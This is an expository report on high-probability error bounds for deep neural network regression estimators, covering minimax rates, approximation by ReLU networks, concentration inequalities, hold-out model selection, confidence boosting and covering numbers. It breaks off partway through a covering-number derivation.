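# High-Probability Error Bounds for Deep Neural Network Estimators: Covering Numbers, Localisation and Sample Splitting

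## The regression problem and three ways to state an error bound

Regression is the task of predicting a numerical outcome from a set of inputs. It is nonparametric when we assume only that the relation between inputs and outcome is reasonably smooth, without fixing a formula for it. Deep neural networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple units with adjustable weights, are now a common tool for regression. An error bound for such a network is a theorem that limits how far the fitted network can lie from the true relation, given the number of observations n. Because the training data are random, this distance is random too, and a high-probability bound is a level that it exceeds only with some small probability δ, the failure probability. Some theorems for deep networks make δ as small as exp(-n^a), with a between 0 and 1. The proofs use approximation theory to bound how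 well a network of a given size can approximate a smooth function, and probability theory to bound how far an average over n observations strays from its expected value.

### The model and the network

The data are n independent pairs of inputs and outcomes from the model

Y = f₀(X) + ξ.

Here X is a vector of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, f₀ is the unknown regression function, and ξ is noise with mean zero at every value of X. Most theorems restrict the noise further. *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) assumes it is normal, while *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2019) assumes that the outcome Y lies between -M and M for a fixed M.

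The usual measure of accuracy for a fitted function f̂ is the squared L2 error,

‖f̂ - f₀‖² = E[(f̂(X) - f₀(X))²],

where the expectation runs over a new input X and holds f̂ fixed. It has a direct link to prediction. Let R(f) = E[(Y - f(X))²] be the average squared prediction loss of a function f on new data. Since Y - f(X) equals ξ + (f₀(X) - f(X)), squaring gives the noise variance, the squared gap between f₀ and f, and a cross term whose mean is zero. So R(f) - R(f₀) = ‖f - f₀‖², and a function that predicts almost as well as f₀ must lie close to f₀.

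The networks in this theory mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units sit in L hidden layers, and L is the depth. In a fully connected network of width H, every hidden layer has H units and each unit takes input from all units in the layer before. The first hidden layer then has (d+1)H parameters, each later hidden layer has H² + H, and the output has H + 1, for a total of

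W = (d+1)H + (L-1)(H² + H) + H + 1.

A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each has W = 9 + 12 + 4 = 25 parameters. With ten inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units each, W = 21,401, and nearly all of those parameters are in the maps between hidden layers. Some authors write W for the width instead.

The network class is the set of all functions that one architecture can represent as its weights vary, usually with a cap on the size of the output. The empirical risk minimiser is the member f̂ of that class with the smallest average loss on the training data,

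Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ - f(Xᵢ))².

### Where the error comes from

The standard analysis splits the error of a fitted network into three parts. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review of the field, set the split out as follows. Take any network f in the class as a comparison, and let f̂ be whatever network the training procedure returns. Adding and subtracting empirical losses gives

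R(f̂) - R(f₀) = [R(f̂) - Rₙ(f̂)] + [Rₙ(f̂) - Rₙ(f)] + [Rₙ(f) - R(f)] + [R(f) - R(f₀)].

The last bracket equals ‖f - f₀‖². When f is as close to f₀ as the class permits, this is the approximation error, which is a property of the architecture and would remain with unlimited data. The first and third brackets are gaps between an average over n observations and its expected value. Their sum is the estimation error, which is at most twice the largest such gap over the class. The second bracket is at most the optimisation error, the amount by which the training loss of f̂ exceeds the smallest training loss in the class. This error is zero for the empirical risk minimiser.

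Most theorems in this field assume that the optimisation error is zero. This is a strong assumption, because gradient descent on a network is not generally guaranteed to find the minimiser. Schmidt-Hieber keeps the error in the analysis as Δₙ, the expected gap in training loss between the estimator and the minimiser, and proves upper and lower bounds on the expected squared error. Once Δₙ exceeds the statistical rate by a constant factor, the expected squared error is of the same order as Δₙ, so a sharper proof cannot remove the optimisation error.

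The estimation error offers more room for improvement. Bounding it by the largest gap over the whole class gives a term of order √(W/n) for networks of fixed depth, up to logarithms. A finer argument reduces this to order W/n by using the small variance of the loss differences for networks close to f₀. For a function of four inputs with two bounded derivatives, Jiao and colleagues' rates are n^(-1/3) by the first argument and n^(-1/2) by the second.

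### Smoothness and the best possible rate

The smallest achievable error depends on the smoothness β of f₀, which is roughly its number of bounded derivatives. For a whole number β, the usual definition requires β-1 continuous derivatives, the last of which changes at a bounded rate. Fractional values of β describe intermediate degrees of smoothness.

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best rate that any method can achieve for such functions. For a function with p derivatives and d inputs, the optimal rate for the L2 distance is n^(-p/(2p+d)). Squaring it and writing β for p gives the benchmark for squared L2 error:

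n^(-2β/(2β+d)).

This is the minimax rate. Some method attains it for every β-smooth function, and no method improves on it for the worst such function.

An example with small bumps shows where the exponent comes from. Divide the input cube into m^d equal cells, and suppose f₀ either has a bump or is flat in each cell. A bump of width 1/m can be at most about m^(-β) high without breaking the smoothness condition. Each cell receives about n/m^d observations. Detecting a bump of height m^(-β) under noise of fixed size takes about m^(2β) observations, so detection begins to fail when n/m^d is about m^(2β), that is, when m is about n^(1/(2β+d)). At that resolution any method gets a fixed fraction of the cells wrong, and each mistake adds a squared error of about m^(-2β) in its cell, which is n^(-2β/(2β+d)). Jiao and colleagues make the argument rigorous for normal noise with Fano's inequality,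 a result from information theory that limits how reliably the true hypothesis can be picked out of many similar ones.

The exponent falls quickly as d grows. If β = 2 and we ignore constants, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one input, 11 times as much with ten inputs, and 67 million times as much with a hundred. This limit applies to every method, including neural networks, unless f₀ or the data have extra structure. Schmidt-Hieber, for example, assumes that f₀ is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of variables in each function then replaces d in the exponent.

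### How large a network has to be

To reach the minimax rate, a network class must contain a function close to f₀ without being much larger than necessary. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proved the result on which much of the later work rests. For every accuracy ε between 0 and 1 there is one ReLU architecture that can approximate every function in the unit ball of β-smooth functions to within ε at all inputs. Its depth is at most c(log(1/ε) + 1), and it has at most

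c ε^(-d/β) (log(1/ε) + 1)

weights, where c depends only on d and β.

Yarotsky's construction starts with a grid of (N+1)^d points in the input cube. It takes the Taylor polynomial of f₀ of degree β-1 around each point, then blends neighbouring polynomials with weights that sum to one. The error is at most a constant times N^(-β), so N of order ε^(-1/β) is enough for error ε. The factor ε^(-d/β) comes from the number of grid points.

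The network still has to compute the polynomials, and for that it must multiply. A ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions, so it can multiply only approximately. Yarotsky reduces multiplication to squaring through the identity xy = ½((x+y)² - x² - y²). For squaring, take the tooth function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Composing it with itself s times gives a sawtooth gₛ with 2^(s-1) teeth, and

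x² ≈ x - g₁(x)/4 - g₂(x)/16 - … - gₘ(x)/4^m,

with an error of at most 4^(-(m+1)). Each further layer cuts the error by a factor of four, so log(1/ε) layers suffice, up to a constant. This is the source of the logarithm in the weight count.

Yarotsky also showed that this number of weights is nearly optimal. If the depth grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε), a single architecture that can approximate every function in the class to within ε needs at least ε^(-d/β) weights, up to logarithmic factors. However, the constant c can be very large, because the Taylor step alone contributes a factor of 2^d d^β/β!, which is 51,200 for d = 10 inputs and β = 2.

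Combining this result with the estimation error recovers the minimax rate. A network with W parameters has an approximation error of about W^(-β/d) at every input, or W^(-2β/d) after squaring, and an estimation error of about W/n by the finer argument. Increasing W reduces the squared approximation error but increases the estimation error. The two are equal when W is about n^(d/(2β+d)), and both are then about n^(-2β/(2β+d)). Farrell and colleagues use Yarotsky's architecture this way and reach Stone's rate up to a factor of log⁴ n, though they consider the architecture artificial and the result mainly of theoretical interest.

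### In expectation, in probability, and with probability 1 - δ

Let Z be the squared L2 error of the fitted network. Z depends on the training sample, so an error bound must specify in what sense Z is small.

A bound in expectation has the form E[Z] ≤ r, where the average is over all possible samples. It can hold even if the fit is very poor on some samples, provided they are rare enough.

A bound in probability, written Z = O_P(rₙ), means that for every δ > 0 there is a constant C(δ) such that Z exceeds C(δ)rₙ with probability at most δ once n is large enough. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, Stone (1980) used this idea to define an achievable rate for estimating a function at a single point. The notation does not specify how fast C(δ) grows as δ shrinks or how large n has to be.

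A bound that holds with probability at least 1 - δ gives an explicit level t(δ) that Z exceeds with probability at most δ. The level often has the form A + Bγ/n, where γ = log(1/δ). Farrell and colleagues prove a bound of this type in which the user chooses γ.

A small example shows how these guarantees convert into one another. Take n = 10,000, d = 4 and β = 2, so that the minimax rate is n^(-1/2) = 0.01. Let f₀ and all the networks in the class take values between -1 and 1, which means that Z can never exceed 4. Suppose, with constants chosen only for illustration, that for every δ

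Z ≤ 0.01 + 10γ/n with probability at least 1 - δ.

Integrating the tail gives a bound in expectation, because the mean of a non-negative random variable is the integral, over all t ≥ 0, of the probability that the variable exceeds t. Up to t = 0.01 that probability is at most 1, which contributes at most 0.01. Beyond that, the probability that Z exceeds 0.01 + u is at most exp(-nu/10), whose integral over u ≥ 0 is 10/n = 0.001. Hence E[Z] ≤ 0.011, so the conversion adds only 0.001. Jiao and colleagues use the same step to obtain an expectation bound for bounded losses.

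Converting a bound on E[Z] into a high-probability bound requires Markov's inequality, P(Z ≥ t) ≤ E[Z]/t. If E[Z] ≤ 0.011, this gives only Z ≤ 0.011/δ with probability at least 1 - δ.

| Failure probability δ | Level from the original bound | Level from the mean, by Markov |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.017 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | 0.024 | 11,000 |

Since Z is at most 4, the last two entries in the Markov column carry no information. As δ shrinks, the original bound grows with log(1/δ), while the bound from Markov's inequality grows with 1/δ. The mean alone cannot give a useful bound for these values of δ, because a Z that equals 4 on one sample in 364 and zero on all the others also has a mean of about 0.011.

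The difference matters most when an analyst needs many fits to succeed at once, because the failure probabilities add up. If 1,000 networks each have δ equal to one in a million, the chance that any of them exceeds its bound is at most one in a thousand. Under the original bound, all 1,000 errors are then below 0.024 with probability at least 0.999. The mean error alone gives no useful bound at that δ.

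Many theorems hold only for one particular δ, so we cannot bound E[Z] by integrating the tail. If Z cannot exceed 4, we still have E[Z] ≤ t + 4δ, where t is the bound on Z that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the extra term is a negligible 4 × 10⁻⁸ when δ = 1/n², but 0.2 when δ = 0.05, which is twenty times the rate. If the outputs are unbounded, even a tiny δ does not control the mean, because the rare bad fits could have arbitrarily large error.

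Both an expectation bound and a bound for every δ imply a bound in probability, but a bound in probability implies neither of them. For example, let Z equal 4 with probability 1/log n and rₙ otherwise. Then Z = O_P(rₙ), because 1/log n tends to zero. But the mean of Z is at least 4/log n, which is about 0.43 at n = 10,000 and shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n. A lower bound in probability does imply a lower bound on the mean, because if Z is at least t with probability p, then E[Z] is at least pt.

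Published theorems on deep networks differ in which of these guarantees they give. Schmidt-Hieber bounds the expected squared error of sparse ReLU networks by covering the network class with small balls. For a β-smooth f₀, the bound is n^(-2β/(2β+d)) up to a factor of log³ n. *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (Imaizumi and Fukumizu, 2018) bounds the error itself, with probability at least 1 - c/n² for a constant c, for functions that are smooth only within separate regions of the input space. Farrell and colleagues bound the error of fully connected networks with a failure probability of exp(-n^(d/(β+d)) log⁸ n), but their rate of n^(-β/(β+d)) log⁸ n is slower than Schmidt-Hieber's.

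Markov's inequality turns Schmidt-Hieber's expectation bound into a high-probability bound with a 1/δ factor. Farrell and colleagues cap the network outputs, so their high-probability bound can be converted into an expectation bound without materially weakening it. Imaizumi and Fukumizu cap the network weights at a level that grows as a power of n, but they set no fixed cap on the outputs. Converting their high-probability bound would therefore need a further argument, and they state an expectation bound as a separate corollary, with an added term for the optimisation error.

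## Judging networks on data they were not trained on

A high-probability bound is easiest to prove for a network that an analyst has already trained and now tests on new data. Suppose the analyst fits a network f to one set of observations and keeps m others aside. Once training ends, f is a fixed function. Its losses on the held-out observations are independent of one another and have mean R(f), so the held-out loss

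R̂ₘ(f) = (1/m) Σ (Yᵢ - f(Xᵢ))²

is an average of m independent terms. Classical inequalities limit how far such an average strays from its mean. They apply whatever the size of the network and however the analyst trained it.

### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

Let U₁, …, Uₘ be independent random variables with the same mean μ, let Ū be their average, and let t be any positive number.

Hoeffding's inequality needs only a range. If every Uᵢ lies in a fixed interval of length B, then

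P(μ - Ū ≥ t) ≤ exp(-2mt²/B²).

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. If every Uᵢ lies within b of μ and has variance at most σ², then

P(μ - Ū ≥ t) ≤ exp(-mt² / (2σ² + 2bt/3)).

The same bounds hold for Ū - μ.

Both proofs apply Markov's inequality to an exponential. For any s > 0, the average is below μ by at least t exactly when exp(s Σ(μ - Uᵢ)) is at least exp(smt). The probability of this is at most exp(-smt) times the mean of the exponential, which is a product of m factors by independence. For variables in an interval of length B, each factor is at most exp(s²B²/8), and setting s = 4t/B² gives Hoeffding's inequality. Bernstein's proof instead bounds each factor by exp(s²σ²/(2 - 2bs/3)), which is smaller when the variance is small, and sets s = t/(σ² + bt/3). The failure probability falls exponentially in m because there are m factors.

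Setting each right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives two bounds, each of which holds with probability at least 1 - δ. As before, γ = log(1/δ).

- Hoeffding: μ ≤ Ū + B√(γ/(2m)).
- Bernstein: μ ≤ Ū + σ√(2γ/m) + 2bγ/(3m).

If the outcomes and the network outputs all lie between -M and M, the squared loss lies between 0 and 4M², and Hoeffding's inequality gives R(f) ≤ R̂ₘ(f) + 4M²√(γ/(2m)), where γ = log(1/δ). With M = 1, m = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.086. Halving it takes four times as many held-out observations. Bernstein's inequality can improve the constant but not the order 1/√m, because the loss of even a perfect network varies with the noise.

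Without further assumptions, an analyst can use held-out data to certify how well a network predicts, but not how close it is to f₀. R(f) is the noise variance plus the squared L2 error, and the analyst does not know the noise variance. Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2003) proved that every estimate of the average noise variance converges arbitrarily slowly for some distribution of X and Y. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Splitting the Data*, take the same position for classification and aim only to do as well as possible within a given class of rules. That aim requires only comparisons between networks, in which the unknown noise variance cancels.

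### Why the variance shrinks with the error

The excess loss of f on one observation is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the true function,

D = (Y - f(X))² - (Y - f₀(X))².

Its mean is the squared L2 error, which this section writes as r = ‖f - f₀‖². A difference of two squares factorises, so

D = (f₀(X) - f(X)) · (2Y - f(X) - f₀(X)).

The second factor is at most 4M in absolute value. Hence D² ≤ 16M²(f(X) - f₀(X))², and taking means gives the variance condition

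Var(D) ≤ E[D²] ≤ 16M²r = 16M² E[D].

Squared loss is curved at its minimum, so near f₀ the mean and variance of the excess loss both grow with the square of the network's distance from f₀. A network close to f₀ therefore has an excess loss that is small on average and varies little across observations.

Bernstein's inequality turns the condition into a faster bound. D lies within b = 8M² of its mean. With D̄ for the average of D over the held-out observations, the inequality gives, with probability at least 1 - δ,

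r ≤ D̄ + √(32M²rγ/m) + 16M²γ/(3m).

The unknown r appears on both sides. Since √(xy) ≤ x/2 + y/2 for non-negative x and y, the square root is at most r/2 + 16M²γ/m. Moving r/2 to the left and doubling gives

r ≤ 2D̄ + 43M²γ/m,

with 128/3 rounded up to 43. The margin is now of order 1/m, at the price of a factor 2 in front of D̄.

The gain comes from the standard deviation of D̄, which is at most 4M√(r/m) and so is smaller than r when r exceeds 16M²/m. Held-out data can therefore distinguish f from f₀ when r is a large enough multiple of M²/m, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require a multiple of M²/√m. For M = 1, m = 5,000, δ = 0.01 and a network with r = 0.01, Bernstein's inequality puts D̄ within 0.022 of r, while Hoeffding's inequality puts it within 0.17.

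### Choosing among K networks

Suppose the analyst has trained K networks f₁, …, f_K and picks the one with the smallest held-out loss. Let r_k be the squared L2 error of f_k and D̄_k its average excess loss on the held-out data. The analyst cannot compute D̄_k because f₀ is unknown. But each D̄_k is the held-out loss of f_k minus that of f₀, so the selected network also has the smallest D̄_k.

Bernstein's inequality does not apply directly to the chosen network, because the held-out data determined which network it is. The union bound solves this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So the analyst requires the inequality to hold for all K networks at once and allows each a failure probability of δ/(K+1). The remaining share covers a bound in the other direction for the best network,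 whose error is r_min. With λ = log((K+1)/δ), the following statements hold together with probability at least 1 - δ:

- r_k ≤ 2D̄_k + (128/3)M²λ/m for every k;
- D̄_k ≤ (3/2)r_min + (64/3)M²λ/m for the best network.

The chosen network has a D̄_k no larger than that of the best network. Its error r̂ therefore satisfies

r̂ ≤ 3r_min + 86M² log((K+1)/δ)/m.

Apart from constants, choosing among K networks using m held-out observations adds log(K/δ)/m to the error bound. With K = 100, m = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, this term is log(10,000)/5,000, or about 0.0018. With 10,000 networks it would be about 0.0028, so a hundred times as many candidates increases the term by only about half.

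The constants matter at this sample size. With M = 1 the full term is 0.16, while the same argument with Hoeffding's inequality gives r̂ ≤ r_min + 0.24. The faster rate has a clearer advantage at m = 500,000, where the two terms are 0.0016 and 0.024. The factor 86 also reflects a worst-case bound on E[D²]. If the noise has standard deviation s at every input, E[D²] equals 4s²r plus the mean fourth power of f - f₀. For s = 0.5 and a network close to f₀, that is about r, a sixteenth of the value used in the bound.

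The textbook version of this result predates deep networks. Györfi, Kohler and colleagues (2002), in *Splitting the Sample*, a chapter of their book on nonparametric regression, bound the mean error of the chosen estimate. If outcomes and estimates lie between -M and M, then for every η > 0

E[r̂] ≤ (1+η) E[r_min] + c(1 + log K)/m, where c = M²(16/η + 35 + 19η).

The bound holds at every sample size, and its only assumption about the distribution of the data is that the outcomes are bounded. Taking η = 1 gives c = 70M², and a smaller η brings the leading factor closer to 1 but raises c. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, the variance condition and the union bound to show that the error of the chosen estimate exceeds (1+η) times its average held-out excess loss by s or more with probability at most K exp(-ms/c). Integrating this high-probability bound gives the bound on the mean, which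 is all the theorem states.

The candidates can be any functions, provided the held-out data played no part in producing them. They can be networks of different sizes, networks trained from different random starting points, or 100 snapshots of one network during training. The bound is relative to the networks the analyst actually trained, so it does not assume that any of them is an empirical risk minimiser.

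The bound does not cover two uses of the held-out data. First, if an analyst designs new networks after looking at the held-out losses, those networks depend on the held-out data and the argument no longer applies to them. Second, the winner's held-out loss is too optimistic an estimate of its R(f), because it is the smallest of K noisy numbers. With M = 1, K = 100, m = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, the Hoeffding margin for the winner is 0.12 instead of 0.086. A third data set, used neither to train nor to choose, restores the smaller margin.

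*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review that traces sample splitting at least to the statistician David Cox in 1975, points out that splitting leaves unused any information in the selection data beyond what the choice required. Cross-fitting, in which the parts swap roles, recovers some of it.

### Letting the data choose width and depth

Hold-out selection solves the problem, left open by many theorems on deep networks, of choosing the network size when the smoothness β is unknown. The size that balances approximation and estimation error, about n^(d/(2β+d)) parameters, depends on β. In Schmidt-Hieber's work, the number of non-zero weights must likewise suit the unknown function. Farrell and colleagues let the user fix a value of β, so their rate depends on the smaller of the chosen and true values, and they do not address how to choose β adaptively.

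Network size matters in practice. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, proved that fully connected ReLU networks reach the minimax rate up to a factor of log⁶ n. For a function of d inputs with smoothness β, one of their designs has depth of order log n and width of order n^(d/(2(2β+d))). With d = 4 and n = 10,000, that power of n is about 22 for β = 1, 10 for β = 2 and 5 for β = 4. In a remark, they recommend training networks of several widths and depths on about half the data and using the rest to choose among them.

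A short list of candidates is enough if the number of parameters doubles from one candidate to the next, because some candidate then has between one and two times the ideal number. Its approximation error is no larger than at the ideal size, and its estimation error is at most about twice as large. For n = 10,000, the 14 sizes 2, 4, 8, …, 16,384 cover the range. In general, the number of candidates K grows like log n, so the error added by choosing among them is only of order log(log n)/m.

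The held-out part can also be small. Holding out n/log n observations leaves nearly all the data for training, and the added error is of order log n · log(log n)/n, which is smaller than n^(-2β/(2β+d)) for every β once n is large. Holding out half is simpler and raises the error by a factor of 2^(2β/(2β+d)), which is less than 2. For classifiers, the 2018 paper *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* similarly recommends, without a full proof, training on a share of the data that tends to one.

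Kohler, Krzyżak and Langer (2019), in *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks*, extended the argument to networks. They consider functions that depend on only d* of the d inputs in each region of the input space, where the relevant inputs can differ between regions. Their estimator is a sum of small fully connected networks, and the number of these subnetworks determines its flexibility. They use half of the data to fit estimators with 2, 4, 8 and so on subnetworks, about log n candidates in all, and the other half to choose among them. The expected squared L2 error is at most of order n^(-2β/(2β+d*)) log³ n. The method requires upper bounds on β and on the number of flat boundaries of each region, but not the values of β or d*.

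Their theorem also allows unbounded outcomes, provided that E[exp(cY²)] is finite for some c > 0. They truncate the estimates at a level of order log n, and the error from choosing a network becomes log² n · (1 + log K)/m. The extra log² n adds less than the estimation error already does in their analysis, so it does not change the rate.

Their experiments use hold-out selection with far fewer observations than the theory requires for any guarantee. With n = 100 or 200 observations of ten inputs, they chose among 90 combinations of depth, width and number of subnetworks using 20 or 40 held-out points. For δ = 0.05 and 20 points, log(K/δ)/m is 0.37 before constants. The selected networks nevertheless had lower median error than five other methods in 8 of 12 settings. Errors varied widely over the 50 repetitions, and in one setting the median was 0.55 with an interquartile range of 0.68. Fifty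 repetitions are also too few to estimate how often a very bad fit occurs if it happens in well under one run in fifty.

They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, using 500 hours for training and selection and the other 16,879 only for the final comparison. Their estimator's error was 0.17 as a fraction of the error from predicting the average, compared with 0.37 for the next best. Hourly counts are not independent, so the inequalities above do not apply unless blocks of time are used to control the dependence.

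### Raising the probability of success

Held-out data can also turn a bound in expectation into a useful high-probability bound. This method, called confidence boosting, trains k networks on separate blocks of N observations each and keeps the one with the smallest held-out loss.

Suppose that a network trained on N observations has an expected squared L2 error of at most A(N). By Markov's inequality, its error exceeds e·A(N) with probability at most 1/e, about 37%. The blocks are independent, so all k networks exceed that level with probability at most e^(-k). Taking k to be log(2/δ), rounded up, makes this at most δ/2. The other δ/2 goes to the choice on held-out data. With probability at least 1 - δ, the chosen network then satisfies

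r̂ ≤ 3e·A(N) + 86M² log(2(k+1)/δ)/m.

The number of networks k grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. As an illustration, the table uses 20,000 observations, half for training and half for choosing among the networks, with M = 1 and A(N) = N^(-1/2). This A(N) is the minimax rate for d = 4 and β = 2 with its constant set to 1. The last column shows the bound from Markov's inequality for a single network trained on all 20,000 observations.

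| Failure probability δ | Blocks k | Observations per block | Level by boosting | Level by Markov alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 2,500 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1,666 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 1,250 | 0.31 | 7.1 |
| 0.000001 | 15 | 666 | 0.46 | 7,100 |

At δ = 0.05, boosting does more harm than good because it splits the data with little need. At δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives a meaningful error bound, while Markov's inequality does not.

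The idea comes from the theory of learning algorithms in the late 1980s. *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for $L_2$-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2022) credits it to Schapire (1990) and describes it as replacing a dependence on 1/δ with one on log(1/δ). Schapire's article extended results in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988), on learning models that look different but are equally powerful. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) describes the original procedure, in which the analyst divides the data at random into a+1 equal parts, trains on a of them and validates on the last.

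Later work refined the validation step. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) treats a family of losses that includes squared loss with bounded outcomes and predictions. It uses a condition like the variance condition above to obtain a final bound that decreases like 1/n instead of 1/√n, with an extra factor of log(1/δ). *Better scalability under potentially heavy-tailed feedback* (2020) extends boosting to losses with occasional extreme values and obtains a success probability of at least 1 - kδ - e^(-k), where δ is the failure probability of each validation. The term e^(-k) covers the case in which no block produces a good network, and kδ is a union bound on the probability that at least one of the k validations fails.

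The 2022 paper on stable algorithms validates each network on all the data outside its own block, so it needs no separate held-out set. It then selects the network whose training and validation errors are closest. This controls the gap between the two errors, but it could select a network that does equally badly on both.

The number of runs needed depends on which quantity Markov's inequality is applied to. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) illustrates this for classification in which several answers may be correct. If the expected error rate is at most ε/16, each run has an error rate of at most ε/4 with probability at least 3/4, and log₄(2/δ) runs are enough. If the expected error rate is only known to be within ε/8 of some larger level a, Markov's inequality guarantees only that each run succeeds with probability of order ε, and the number of runs rises to (8/(3ε)) log(2/δ).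 For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 4 runs in the first case and 1,413 in the second. In regression, the argument should therefore start from the squared L2 error, which can fall to zero, rather than from R(f), which never falls below the noise variance.

Boosting also helps with networks trained by gradient descent, where the strongest results are often bounds in expectation. For independent data, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, report a bound of order n^(-2β/(2β+d)+ε) on the expected squared L2 error, for any ε > 0. The network size and number of descent steps grow only polynomially in n. If outcomes are bounded and network outputs are capped, boosting turns the expectation bound into a high-probability bound. A failure probability of 1/n² requires about 2 log n blocks, and n^ε absorbs the resulting logarithmic factor.

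Requiring a much smaller failure probability slows the rate. Suppose that A(N) = N^(-θ), with θ = 2β/(2β+d), and that the analyst divides n training observations into k blocks. Each network is then trained on only n/k observations, and the level rises from n^(-θ) to k^θ n^(-θ). For δ = exp(-n^a), k must be about n^a, so the level becomes n^(-θ(1-a)), a slower rate for every a > 0. With θ = a = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the analyst trains 100 networks on 100 observations each, and the level is of order 0.1 instead of 0.01.

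In a bound of the form A + Bγ/n, by contrast, γ = √n adds only B/√n, which has the same order as the rate when θ = 1/2. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) makes the same comparison for a classification algorithm with a sharp bound in expectation. The factor log(1/δ) multiplies the error of the boosted algorithm but is only an added term in the optimal bound. A proof has to analyse the single network trained on all the data to reach a failure probability of exp(-n^a) at the full rate.

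### Why the training data need a different argument

The inequalities above do not apply to a network evaluated on its own training data. They require f to be fixed before the observations are drawn, but the empirical risk minimiser f̂ depends on those observations. Its training losses are therefore not independent, and their mean is not R(f̂).

The training loss can be far below the risk even when n is large. Let f₀ be zero everywhere and let Y be 1 or -1 with equal probability, whatever the input. Then R(f) ≥ 1 for every fixed function f. But if the inputs are all different, a large enough network can pass through all n points, so its training loss is zero however large n is. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each fixed function, so samples that make its training loss misleadingly low are rare, but these samples differ from function to function. Minimising the training loss favours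 a function for which the observed sample is misleading.

Some simple classification rules limit the influence of each observation enough that the same data can be used for training and for estimating error. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates*, studied rules that depend only on the k observations nearest to the new input. They proved that even an error estimate that leaves out one observation at a time, with no separate held-out set, misses by more than a given amount with probability at most A exp(-Bn). This argument does not carry over to networks, because a single observation can change all of a network's weights.

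The union bound could in principle cover every network in the class, including f̂. A class with real-valued weights is infinite, but a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. With 32 bits per weight, the network with 25 parameters from the earlier example has at most 2^800 versions, so log K is about 555. For n = 10,000, log K/n is then 0.055. For the network with 21,401 parameters, log K is about 475,000 and log K/n is 47. For moderate M, a bound of this size is useless because the error cannot exceed 4M². The count is wasteful because it includes two networks separately even if they differ only in the last bit of one weight and make almost identical predictions.

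## Measuring the size of a class of networks

A proof can extend the union bound to an infinite class of networks by applying it to a finite list of representatives, chosen so that every network in the class is close to one of them. If two networks differ by at most 0.001 at every input, for example, a bound on the error of one is almost a bound on the error of the other. The proof then adds a small term for the gap between each network and its representative, and the length of the list replaces K, the number of networks.

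### Covering numbers

For a radius τ > 0, a τ-cover of a class of functions is a finite list of functions g₁, …, g_N such that every f in the class lies within distance τ of at least one of them. The distance between two functions f and g can be, for example, the largest gap |f(x) - g(x)| over all inputs x. The covering number N(τ) is the length of the shortest τ-cover, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Many papers write δ for the radius, but this report uses δ for the failure probability.

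For example, take the functions f(x) = ax on the unit interval, with a between -1 and 1. The largest gap between two of them is the difference between their slopes. The function with slope g therefore represents all functions with slopes from g - τ to g + τ, an interval of length 2τ. The slopes fill an interval of length 2, so ten representatives are enough for τ = 0.1.

We can prove by packing that nine functions are not enough. A packing is a set of functions in the class that are all more than a given distance apart. Ten equally spaced slopes from -1 to 1 are at least 2/9, or about 0.22, apart, so no function can be within 0.1 of two of them. Any cover at radius 0.1 therefore needs at least ten functions. In general, the covering number at radius τ is at least the size of the largest packing at distance 2τ.

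With W such parameters and distance measured by the largest gap between corresponding parameters, the covering number N at radius τ is about (1/τ)^W, so log N is about W log(1/τ). Halving the radius adds only W log 2 to log N. Classes without a finite list of parameters are much larger. For the functions on the unit interval with values and slopes between -1 and 1, log N grows like 1/τ, a known result restated in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024).

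### Counting sparse networks

Networks have finitely many parameters, but a change to one weight passes through all later layers, which can magnify it. Schmidt-Hieber bounds this effect and uses the result to bound the covering number of sparse networks.

The class consists of ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers and one output. Let p₀ = d be the number of inputs, p₁, …, p_L the widths of the hidden layers, and p_{L+1} = 1. All weights and added constants lie between -1 and 1, and at most s of them are non-zero. Define

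V = (p₀ + 1)(p₁ + 1) ⋯ (p_{L+1} + 1).

Let f and f* be two networks in the class whose parameters differ by at most η. We move from f* to f by changing the parameters of one layer at a time.

1. **Signals.** The inputs lie between 0 and 1. A unit in layer k adds up p_{k-1} incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight of at most 1 in size, and then adds a constant of at most 1. If the incoming signals are at most A, where A ≥ 1, the unit's output is at most p_{k-1}A + 1, which is no more than (p_{k-1} + 1)A. The signals leaving layer k are therefore at most (p₀ + 1) ⋯ (p_{k-1} + 1).
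2. **A change in one layer.** Replacing the parameters of layer k changes the output of each of its units by at most η(p_{k-1}A + 1), which is at most η(p₀ + 1) ⋯ (p_{k-1} + 1).
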